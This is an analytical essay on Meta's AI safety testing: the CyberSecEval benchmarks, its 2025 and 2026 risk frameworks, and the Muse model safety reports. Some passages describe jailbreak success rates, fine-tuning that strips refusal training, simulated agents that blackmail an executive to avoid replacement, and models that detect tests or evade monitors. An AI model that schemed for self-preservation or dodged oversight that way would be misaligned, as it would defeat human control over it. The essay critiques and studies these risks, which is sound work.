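Meta accepted the point in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (July 2024), where Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues cited Naptime's results and listed getting the most out of the model as their first direction for future work. They nevertheless ran the exploitation tests on Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, without tools like Naptime's. The model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, which they judged was not a breakthrough. Meta does not appear to have published a rerun with better tools since.

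### People, phishing and autonomous attacks

Version 3 also included an uplift study. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with both a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B. The researchers divided the task into four phases and used the participants' logs to count how many each had completed.

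The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, a gain of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). No novice completed all four phases. Most novices felt that they had learned faster with the model, but the experts were less impressed.

Meta summarised this as no significant uplift, which is correct but easy to misread. With so few people, the study could detect only a large effect, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. A rough calculation that treats the phases as independent counts gives a 95% range for novices, from about a quarter fewer phases with the model to nearly twice as many. The result therefore rules out Llama 3 405B having turned novices into experts, at least within an hour, but it is compatible with the model giving them no help or a good deal of it.

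Another problem is that everyone used the model in the second hour. Practice from the first hour may have made it look more useful, and fatigue or an upcoming meeting may have made it look less useful. The researchers sensibly alternated which machine came first, but they could also have alternated which hour included the model. Both machines were also easy, so the study provides little information about harder targets.

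To test phishing, which means deceiving people through personalised messages, each model tried to deceive another language model playing the victim in 250 simulated conversations, and a third model graded the attempts. Four people also graded ten of the conversations on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Human and automatic grades agreed closely, but this doesn't show that real people would react as the simulated victims did.

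Finally, Meta let models attack a practice network on their own. It made 85 runs, 23 with Llama 3 405B and the rest with a smaller Llama, GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen 2. The models were good at surveying the network, but none completed any challenge that Meta rated as high-risk. Wan and colleagues admitted that they had not tried the usual methods for making a model plan and reason, and that a skilled attacker might get further. Project Zero's objection therefore also applies to this test, which matters most for judging whether a model is dangerous.

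### The case for releasing Llama 3

Meta published these results on July 23, 2024, the day it released the weights of Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues present the tests as support for the model's development, and their findings amount to an argument for releasing it. People were not significantly better at cyberattacks with the model than with a search engine. Its offensive abilities were comparable to those of models already available to the public. Developers could reduce the remaining risks with safeguards such as Llama Guard 3. There is no public account of how much this argument influenced Meta's decision, and Wan and colleagues name no result that would have stopped the release. Meta did not publish criteria for withholding a model until 2025.

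The comparison with other models is the best part of the argument. Qwen 2 was already available with open weights, and the automatic grader rated it well above Llama 3 405B at phishing, so withholding Llama would have done little to hinder phishers. But GPT-4 Turbo is a weaker precedent, because its weights were closed. And if every developer justifies its release by pointing to the previous one, the accepted level of risk can rise a long way without anyone deciding that it should.

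With Llama Guard 3 screening both inputs and outputs, Llama 3 405B still complied with about half as many attack requests as it did without the filter. The safeguards help even less when attackers can leave them out.

Weak elicitation is also a more serious fault when testing an open model than a closed one. OpenAI can retest a closed model when better tools appear and restrict it if necessary. Meta had to judge in July 2024 what people could do with Llama 3 405B for as long as copies circulated, including by retraining it for hacking. Testing it without even the tools available that month was a poor way to estimate this. Meta was probably still right about this model, because language models of that period had limited offensive ability. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes how much newer ones have improved. The same tests would have been unreliable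 for a model that was close to dangerous.

### Version 4 and the turn to defence

The new tests in version 4 measure how well models help defenders. The first, AutoPatchBench, appeared in April 2025 on the same day as LlamaFirewall and tests whether a model can repair software flaws. Meta (2025) collected 136 real flaws in open-source C and C++ programs. Researchers had found them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it crash.

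Judging a repair is hard, because a model can stop a crash by deleting the feature that caused it. AutoPatchBench therefore checks each patch in three steps:

1. the program still builds, and the original input no longer crashes it;
2. ten more minutes of fuzzing find no new crash;
3. the repaired program behaves like one that a human developer fixed, judging by the values it holds in memory.

Meta tried several companies' models on 113 of the simpler flaws. This time the models could see error messages and try again, much as Project Zero had recommended. About 60% of their patches passed the first check, but only 5% to 11% passed all three. Security experts then examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's newest models at the time, that had passed the fuzzing. They accepted five. The third check had passed 12, including those five, so seven of its passes were wrong. By the experts'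 judgment, Llama 4 Maverick had repaired about 4% of the flaws. Meta published the figures needed to calculate this.

Later work supports Meta's distrust of simple crash checks. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues published a similar test called PatchBench. According to Daniel Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026), they found that checking only for the crash inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average, and that models often reproduce memorised patches. Memorisation may also affect AutoPatchBench, since its flaws and fixes are public. Models have become far better at this kind of work. On Vals AI's leaderboard, which uses a different test of reproducing and patching flaws, the model in 38th place scores 59%.

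CyberSOCEval, which Meta built with the security company CrowdStrike, followed in September 2025. It tests models on the work of analysts who monitor networks for attacks. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) has 609 questions about the recorded behaviour of malicious software and 588 about reports on attackers. Each question can have several correct answers, and a model must pick all of them and no others. Models from five developers scored 23% to 34% on the first set and 43% to 53% on the second. Random guessing would score below 2%. Models trained to reason at length had less of an advantage than they do in mathematics.

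Deason and colleagues warned that the questions might favour Llama because Llama models had drafted them, although experts reviewed and edited every question on malware. Openness also helped a group at Microsoft find a bug in the malware test's code. Meta corrected the results and thanked the group in the paper.

### What the code detector misses

The Insecure Code Detector has attracted more criticism than the rest of the suite. *SeCodePLT* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, objects that CyberSecEval never runs the code it grades and that some of its tasks have nothing to do with security because no human checked them. Another criticism is that grading security separately from function rewards useless code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example in which a method for making a model's code safer removed nearly everything except the function's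 name, leaving code that had no vulnerability but did nothing. Meta had foreseen this problem and added a quality score, but the score measures only how closely the answer resembles the original text.

Some researchers now avoid static analysis altogether. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) counts a program as insecure only if it misbehaves when attacked, on the grounds that a static analyser raises false alarms and cannot show that a suspicious pattern does harm when the program runs.

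The most detailed evidence concerns two other analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, although Meta wrote many of its detector's rules in Semgrep's language. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared the two analysers' warnings with independent security checks. On one benchmark, the analysers caught at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. On another, which kept only tasks that set off the analysers, they caught 80% to 94%. Meta similarly measured its detector's 79% catch rate on tests built from the detector's own matches, so that figure is probably much too high for insecure code in general. If so, my earlier correction from 30% to 36% is too small.

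The overlap also matters for Code Shield, which uses the same detector. When Lunghi and colleagues used analysers' warnings to steer models towards safer code, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons on the second benchmark, but an independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. A developer who used CyberSecEval to test Code Shield would make the same mistake, because CyberSecEval would grade the code by the same rules Code Shield uses to block it.

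Other researchers still use the suite. *CAT-RAG* (2026), which proposes a way to make models write safer code, uses CyberSecEval as its main benchmark and adds a second one that also tests whether the code works. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) tests its family of small security models on half of CyberSOCEval, leaving out the malware questions because they were too long for the models. Meta itself has run version 4 on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These examples show real uptake, but none shows another leading developer using the suite to decide whether a model is safe to release.

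### Unflattering results

Meta published many results that made its own models look bad. Code Llama complied unusually often with requests to help attackers, and its largest version refused most of the harmless requests it was tested on. Llama 3 405B wrote insecure code slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo, and Llama 4 Maverick's patches mostly failed. The public learned what Meta's researchers had found about teenagers on Instagram because an employee leaked it. The CyberSecEval researchers published under their own names, listed the limits of their work and released most of the tests, so Project Zero could show within about two months that one of their conclusions rested on a weak method.

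These admissions did Meta little harm, however. Most of the bad results applied to its competitors as well, and some helped promote Code Shield or Llama Guard. None is known to have delayed a release. The uplift study and the autonomous attack tests could have delayed one, but their results were reassuring. The study was too small to detect moderate help, though, and Meta had not equipped the agents well. These weaknesses need not have been deliberate, since good elicitation was new in 2024 and Meta disclosed both. But a company that wanted to release its model had little reason to test more thoroughly.

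When a developer designs a benchmark, outsiders also depend on the developer's choice of questions. Nathaniel Lubin complained that Meta's reports on harmful content measured the company against its own ability to detect problems, and his complaint applies almost exactly to the insecure-code score. But anyone can inspect the insecure-code detector and replace it with a better one. Outsiders still cannot see which tests Meta ran but did not publish, or know what it would have done if the novices had completed twice as many phases with Llama's help.

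In the invented example's terms, publishing CyberSecEval deserves a likelihood ratio somewhat above the 1.29 for a free tool but well below the 5 for withholding a valuable model. It rates above a free tool because a careless company would have been less inclined to let others check its work. It is also better evidence that the researchers were candid than that Meta was careful in deciding to release Llama 3.

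## What Meta promised to withhold, and how the promise changed in 2026

In May 2024, two months before it released Llama 3 405B, Meta promised to write rules for withholding a dangerous model. It did so by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), along with 15 other companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. If mitigation could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model. Companies could revise their approach if they published the changes and gave reasons. The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty.

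Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* on February 3, 2025, a week before the summit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change over time, lists twelve developers that have published one. Six of the original 16 signatories, including IBM and Mistral, are not on the list, so Meta deserves slight credit for keeping the pledge. But its main American rivals kept it too, and any company, whatever its character, would have found it awkward to be the exception.

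### The 2025 framework

Meta (2025) started with six catastrophic outcomes and described one or more threat scenarios for each, which are paths by which a model could help bring about the outcome. It then listed the abilities a model would need to contribute. In one scenario, a small group with little or moderate skill learns enough science to carry out complex chemical or biological procedures. A model would need graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry to help with this, so Meta would test for that knowledge.

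Three of the outcomes concern cyberattacks:

- an AI system breaks into a large, well-protected corporate network with every step automated;
- an AI system finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them;
- automated long-running scams do widespread economic damage.

The other three concern chemical and biological weapons:

- people with little or moderate skill acquire known weapons of medium impact;
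- highly skilled groups acquire high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones;
- highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

A risk had to meet four criteria to make this list. It had to be *plausible*, meaning that Meta could describe a causal path to the outcome and simulate part of it. It had to be *catastrophic*, with devastating, large-scale effects. It had to be *net new*, meaning that nobody could already cause the same outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools. And it had to be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people would feel the harm at once or nothing feasible could repair it.

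The last criterion excludes most harms that build up slowly. Nothing the New Mexico court found about teenagers and Instagram would meet it, and neither would a chatbot that gradually made lonely people dependent on it. Meta kept all four criteria in 2026, adding that gradual harms "remain serious" but are handled by its other safety and integrity processes. Meta's social media record largely shows how well such processes have worked, so even a perfect framework would not answer that part of the critique.

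For the risks on the list, Meta set three thresholds.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Heading in the 2025 table |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment | Stop development |
| High | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Do not release |
| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift | Release |

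Uplift is how much having the model improves what people can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks and called Meta's commitment to pause development best in class.

### What the wording allowed

How much the headings bound Meta depended on the definitions. In the glossary, Meta explained that a model is critical if "a specified threat scenario would not occur without this particular model". Suppose that *M* is the set of models people can get, and that *S*(*M*) is true when someone could carry out the scenario with them. A model *m* then uniquely enables the scenario only if

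$$S(M\cup\{m\})\ \text{is true and}\ S(M\setminus\{m\})\ \text{is false.}$$

If two models can each help with the same catastrophe, removing one still leaves the other. Neither uniquely enables the scenario, so on a literal reading of the glossary, neither is critical. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that wanted binding rules, asked about this case in the week the framework appeared.

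The high threshold might not catch it either. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has existing resources, including "existing AI models". If the control group already has model A, giving others model B will show little uplift, and Meta could rate B moderate and release it. The case for releasing Llama 3 had rested partly on the same comparison with available models, and Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

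The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have "all" of the enabling capabilities to count. This is slightly unfair, because Meta used the word for the first round of tests, which decided whether to run deeper ones, and a model could reach the high threshold just by helping with key tasks. In practice this may make little difference, since a model that lacked one ability out of five might never have gone on to the deeper tests.

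A critical rating was also reversible. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework, test the model again and might lower the rating to high. For example, a model might supply all the knowledge needed for a weapon while the materials stayed nearly impossible to buy. Lowering the rating would then be reasonable, because the original scenario covered only some of the steps to the catastrophe. But Meta would be rewriting its own rules while it had an expensive model at stake, and no outsider had a say under the framework.

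Meta promised to protect a critical model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This qualification applied only at the critical level. Meta promised security protections for a high-risk model without it, so the more dangerous model had the weaker written guarantee.

The thresholds contained no numbers. Meta explained that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough for definitive metrics, and that senior staff would decide after experts had deliberated. This was probably an honest description of the science in early 2025. Without numbers, however, an outsider could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, although the Seoul signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

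### An edit without an announcement

The framework was inconsistent about which models it covered. Its section on scope included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as in the Seoul text, but its glossary included only models that exceed them. The difference mattered for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because a model could be very dangerous and still only match its rivals.

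Meta removed the contradiction by choosing the narrower scope, within two months of making the safety commitment public and without announcing the change. Zhu found that by March 28, 2025, Meta had replaced the file with one that had the same version number but lacked the words "match or" in the scope section. That was about a week before Meta released the first Llama 4 models, though no public evidence connects the two events, and someone may just have been tidying up. Another change in the new file probably widened the promise. Meta would now refuse to release a model that gave significant uplift towards a *threat scenario*, rather than a *catastrophic outcome*, and scenarios are easier to reach than outcomes.

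### The rewrite of April 2026

The second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, ends with a change log dated April 7, 2026. According to the log, Meta changed the measure for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Meta will do |
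|---|---|---|
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; deploy only if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy only if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
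| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy |

A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. Two equally able models can both be material factors, which closes the main loophole in the old critical test. In the log, Meta says this wording replaces "uniquely enable" for both the high and critical thresholds. That overstates the change, because the high threshold never required a model to uniquely enable anything. It required significant uplift, which is only modestly different from a material contribution.

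The main additions in the log are these:

- *Loss of control* joined the risk domains. Meta defines it as a situation in which people cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with significant influence on the world, and cannot feasibly regain the ability.
- *Named officers*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, now assign the threshold and decide on deployment. The 2025 text had left the decision to "a leadership team".
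- *Preparedness reports* will accompany each frontier release, whether open or closed. Meta has to describe its tests, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, its mitigations and its reasons for deployment. It dated the first one, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), April 28.
- *A wider definition of frontier AI* covers a model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in any of the risk domains, or that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It no longer matters whether Meta is ahead of its rivals.
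- *Reporting rules* will let employees report breaches of the framework confidentially and will protect them from retaliation.

The log omits some important changes, including an improvement to the net-new criterion. Meta now considers whether people could bring about the outcome with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". It no longer counts other companies' models among the tools people already have, so rivals' releases cannot remove a risk from the list. But Meta left the old definition of an uplift study in the glossary, which still allows the control group to use existing AI models. A tester who followed that definition could reintroduce the loophole.

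Zhu counted 81 material changes between the two versions, of which 57 were new commitments, 13 strengthened an old one and 11 weakened or removed one. Someone who read only the log would learn clearly of 27 changes and partly of another 20, but would miss 34. These counts depend on judgement, since Zhu worked with Anthropic's Claude models and no second person coded the texts independently. They also give equal weight to changes of very unequal importance, so dropping the word "stop" counts the same as adding a rule about updating reports.

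Meta openly recorded the new headings in the change log, but its April 8 announcement was less frank. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and does not mention that "Stop" and "Do not release" are gone. Meta also did not explain why it removed them. The new framework commits Meta to recording a justification for each update in the change log, and the Seoul signatories had also promised to give reasons, but the log lists only what changed.

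By then Meta also had a legal duty to publish a framework. A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026 requires large developers to publish one, and to publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Meta took in about that much revenue every three minutes in 2025. Because the law requires a framework, the existence of Meta's 2026 version is almost worthless as evidence of care, though what Meta chose to put in it can still be informative.

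### The example limits

The 2026 text contains numbers, which Meta mostly presents as examples that it may revise.

The cyber limit works as an alarm. Meta first gives the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to break into a single weakly defended machine or solve a self-contained security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The measure is pass@10, the probability of at least one success in ten independent tries. If the chance of success on one try is *p*, then

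$$\text{pass@10}=1-(1-p)^{10}$$

A model reaches the limit if it scores 75% in any category of challenges. If the challenges are equally hard, a model can reach that score with a *p* of only about 13%, or roughly one success in eight tries. Meta then rates the model provisionally high-risk and will not deploy it in the planned form until Meta has run harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model gets through a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alert, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software. Requiring little evidence to trigger the harder tests and much more to confirm the rating is a good design, provided that Meta runs those tests honestly.

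The biological limit is harder to defend. BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, measures whether a model refuses requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. One example Meta gives of its criteria for accepting a model above the moderate threshold is that the model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the requests, and at least 40% when testers use typical techniques for getting around refusals. A model could therefore give harmful answers to as many as 60% of the requests under attack and still meet this criterion. If each try were independent, someone who repeated a request three times would get at least one harmful answer with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to refuse the same questions each time. Meta also treats the criterion as a minimum and may raise it for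 more capable models. But in the same passage Meta requires evidence of "reliable refusal", and a model that refuses or safely answers only 40% of requests is not reliable in the ordinary sense.

Meta also set example limits for a model's tendencies. These apply once the model is capable enough for them to matter, for example if it can do software tasks that take a professional two hours, or carry out a harmful side task without spoiling the one the user asked for. Such a model should score at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, a set of simulations by Anthropic. In these, a model working inside a fictional company can, for instance, blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Meta does not define the scores. If the second is the share of runs in which the model does something harmful, as seems likely,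 a model that resorted to blackmail in half of them would pass. Meta says it will weigh these results with other evidence, so a pass alone is not decisive.

These limits are lenient, and a company looking for praise would probably have picked stricter ones or none. They are useful because outsiders can argue with them. The 2025 framework would not have allowed the analysis in the last two paragraphs.

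Meta also describes what would count as serious evidence of danger from loss of control. One sign is a model that does the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, because new abilities might then appear faster than the company could test for them. Another is a model that recognizes when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and uses this to behave well only during tests. A third is a model that can evade or disable the software that monitors it. In 2025, Meta had promised to account for deception in its tests, but it had set no threshold for models that escape human control.

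### One model under both versions

Suppose Meta finishes a model that would help a small, moderately skilled group make a known chemical weapon. The model is better at chemistry than any earlier Meta model and about as good as a rival's open model that has been available for three months. Meta has trained it to refuse requests for such help and wants to release the weights.

The model might not be in scope under the 2025 framework. It matches the frontier without exceeding it, so the original scope section covers it, but the glossary and the edited file do not. If Meta applies the framework anyway, the model is not critical, because the group could use the rival's model instead. Whether it is high-risk depends on whether the control group in the uplift study has the rival's model. If it does, Meta finds little uplift, rates its own model moderate and releases the weights.

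Under the 2026 framework, the model is in scope because it is better at chemistry than Meta's earlier ones. Meta should rate its risk as high because it could be a material factor in the scenario, whatever the rival has done. Meta may then deploy it only with mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate, and for open weights the mitigations must hold up against people who can retrain the model. Refusal training would almost certainly fail that test, given how cheaply Lermen and his colleagues removed it from Llama 2. Meta could still offer the model through its own apps, where it keeps control. So in this case the 2026 framework would keep the weights private and the earlier version would not, even though only the earlier version contains the words "Do not release".

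Now suppose the rival's model does not exist. The 2025 framework would then be much stricter, because Meta's model would uniquely enable the scenario and no mitigation would survive an open release. Meta would have to restrict access to a small number of experts and pause development while it looked for other barriers. Under the 2026 framework the model would also be critical, and Meta could not release the weights. But development would not automatically pause, and Meta could continue it once it had put safeguards in place and satisfied itself that they worked.

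### A weaker promise or a wider one

Critics of the rewrite can point out that it removed the two clearest sentences Meta had written on the subject. Under the "do not release" rule, if Meta had rated a model high and then released it, the breach would have been obvious. Now the outcome depends on whether Meta's own officers judge the mitigations good enough. The table lets Meta continue developing a critical model if risk is at "acceptable levels", which it doesn't define, although the accompanying text requires a reduction to moderate or lower. The timing also invites suspicion, because Meta published the new rules on the day it presented its tests of Muse Spark. By July it was releasing a model that it had rated high-risk before mitigation, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). If Meta expected to build such models, it had good reason to want the "do not release"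 rule removed.

Defenders can reply that the old table always allowed Meta to release a high-risk model if mitigations reduced the risk enough, despite the heading "Do not release". In the measures column beside that heading, Meta had written "Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", and the heading for moderate-risk models was "Release". The Seoul pledge similarly forbids deployment only when mitigation fails. Even for critical-risk models, Meta now accepts that the necessary security is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which comes close to admitting that work on the model would have to stop for a while.

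The defenders seem to be mostly right about the high threshold. "Deploy only if mitigations work" and "do not deploy unless mitigations work" are the same rule, and the new text adds ways to check whether the mitigations work. In 2025 Meta promised to test the robustness of mitigations only for models it was *not* considering for external release, which was close to backwards. It now promises to do so for all frontier models, with attackers matched to the form of release. It also promises much better elicitation than in its CyberSecEval tests: suitable tools for agents, a generous token budget, a review of transcripts for easily fixed failures, and, before any release of weights, extra training in the dangerous subject. Project Zero had criticised Meta for lacking some of these.

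The new rule may also produce more honest ratings. If a high rating stops a release, everyone who has worked on the model has a reason to argue for a moderate one. That reason is weaker if a high rating leads to more safeguards and a published explanation instead. This is speculative, and the opposite could happen if Meta rates models high and then judges its mitigations too generously, though a report would at least contain some evidence of that.

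The critics have the better case on the critical threshold. The old text required a pause as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, before anyone had worked out whether safeguards would help. Such a rule is crude, but it protects a company from its own optimism when optimism is most tempting. Meta made it easier to continue development by replacing the rule with a condition that Meta itself will judge, and by changing "strictly limited to a small number of experts" to a promise to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls".

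The existence of either version should not move a sceptic much, because the first fulfilled a pledge that Meta's main rivals also kept and the second fulfilled a legal duty. The detail in the 2026 text is better evidence, because the law did not require Meta to publish a 40% limit that critics could attack. In the earlier example's terms, that detail might justify a likelihood ratio a little above the one for a free tool, though the unannounced edit of March 2025 and the missing justifications lower it. Such detail is also what one would expect from a selectively careful company, since the framework concentrates on the dangers that governments ask about.

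### How rivals' promises moved

Meta's rivals have loosened their commitments too, often by more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as sets of if-then commitments, in which a finding triggers a response. Companies have usually softened the response rather than the trigger. The table gives Zhu's counts for one revision by each of six companies. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

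| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Changes missing from the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 11% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

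Anthropic's change is the closest parallel. Its earlier policy committed it to pausing training if a model became too capable for its security. In February 2026, six weeks before Meta's rewrite, it replaced this with a promise to delay as needed while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic explained at length why it was giup up such unilateral commitments, whereas Meta gave no reason. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade and manipulate people. Meta is therefore not alone in leaving out the slower social harms, and the omission is weak evidence about whether it is repeating Instagram's history.

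Meta added a numerical limit while other developers were removing numbers from their rules. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in September 2025. In June 2026, xAI dropped its rule that a model must be dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, two months after Meta adopted its own MASK limit.

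## What Meta's safety tests of the Muse models found

Meta first applied its rewritten framework to Muse Spark, which it launched on April 8, 2026 as the model behind its chatbot, Meta AI. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes it as the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta created in 2025 and spent billions of dollars to staff and equip. Meta published the test results in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which is more than 150 pages long. California's law also required Meta, as a large developer, to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it released the model, but not in nearly this much detail.

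Meta has since assessed three more Muse models under its framework and published the ratings.

| Model | Safety document (2026) | Where Meta could not rule out high risk before mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Report, April 28 | Chemical and biological |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode that reasons for longer | Report, June 3 | Chemical and biological |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Report, July 9 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity |
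| Muse Wonder | Model card, October | Chemical and biological |

Each time, Meta concluded that its mitigations had reduced the residual risk to moderate or lower, the level at which the framework allows release. Either good safeguards or lenient grading could explain why every model was approved, so the measurements are more informative than the ratings.

### Three versions of one model

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous question might be ignorant of the answer, or it might know the answer and withhold it. To tell these apart, Meta tested up to three configurations of Muse Spark 1.1:

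- *Helpful* is a variant without refusal training, which gives an upper bound on what the model can do.
- *Muse Spark 1.1* is the released model without any filters around it.
- *System* is what customers get: the released model together with Meta's filters and other safeguards.

Suppose a tester asks all three configurations how to rescue a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. The first answers, so the tester can measure the model's knowledge. If the second refuses, the refusal training has worked. If the second answers and the third doesn't, the filters have blocked the answer. Meta calls the second configuration "unmitigated", which is a little misleading because refusal training is itself a mitigation.

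Meta leaves refusals out when it scores ability. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right, its score is 60%, not 48%. This keeps refusals from being mistaken for a lack of knowledge. But if the model knew the answers to all 20 questions it refused, it could have answered 68% correctly, and only testing a variant that answers everything could show that.

Comparisons with rivals are rougher because Meta can test their models only as they are sold. Meta gives no scores for Anthropic's Claude on most of the biology tests because Claude refused too often. In April, Meta also measured Muse Spark's refusals on the finished Meta AI chatbot but tested rival models through their developer services. Consumer chatbots may have stricter filters, so this difference could explain some of Muse Spark's lead in refusals.

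### Chemical and biological weapons

Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk in this domain because it could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would materially contribute to one of the framework's threat scenarios. That caution seems reasonable given the model's scores. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, and Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta had released a year earlier, scored 26.1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Muse Spark also scored 88.4% on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge with possible weapons uses, while experts had scored about 60% on a subset of the questions.

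Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on what it calls bottlenecks, which seem to be the steps where a would-be attacker is most likely to get stuck. The best open model scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53.3% against 66.7%), higher on biological threats (56.3% against 50.0%) and the same on practical execution (92.0%). Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have rated Muse Spark moderate on the grounds that attackers already had an equally good model. It rated the model high instead, so the new definition seems to have mattered the first time Meta used it.

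The main published evidence that the mitigations work is the refusal rate. Meta AI refused 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER and 99.4% of those in a set about chemical agents. The framework gives 80% as an example of a minimum refusal rate for BioTIER, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (75.4%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.2%) would both have missed. Their developers may rely more on other safeguards or permit some questions that Meta blocks, so these figures don't show that the rival models are more dangerous overall.

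The framework's other BioTIER limit, 40%, applies when testers try to get around refusals. Meta's scorecards contain no BioTIER figure for this case. The nearest substitute is StrongREJECT, a set of requests that break Meta's content rules in many areas. When another AI model attacked Muse Spark over several turns, adapting its approach, 44.6% of the attacks succeeded. The test left out Meta AI's filters, which would probably have stopped some of them. But if BioTIER requests had succeeded at the same rate, Muse Spark would have withstood about 55% of them and passed comfortably, mainly because the limit is so low.

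Muse Spark Contemplating did slightly worse, refusing 95.4% of BioTIER requests compared with 98.0%. The share of requests it did not refuse therefore more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.6%. Meta nevertheless said the refusals continued to perform robustly. It also postponed a full assessment of whether this version could help skilled groups develop biological weapons with new capabilities, one of the framework's catastrophic outcomes. Meta thought this risk might be similar to the other biological risks, and said it would complete the assessment when a future deployment required it.

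Besides refusals, Meta uses systems to deter people who keep making dangerous requests and to monitor users' behaviour over long periods. It does not describe all its safeguards, because a description could help people defeat them. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but it means outsiders cannot judge a large part of the case for lowering the rating from high to moderate. Meta could let an independent reviewer examine the safeguards in confidence and publish only the verdict.

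### Cyberattacks

In April, Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate or lower even without mitigations. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, with one try at each. Allowing ten tries could only have raised this figure, so Muse Spark probably reached the framework's 75% alarm threshold. It solved none of the ten longer attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. The two-stage procedure therefore seems to have worked as intended, since the harder test removed a suspicion raised by the easier one.

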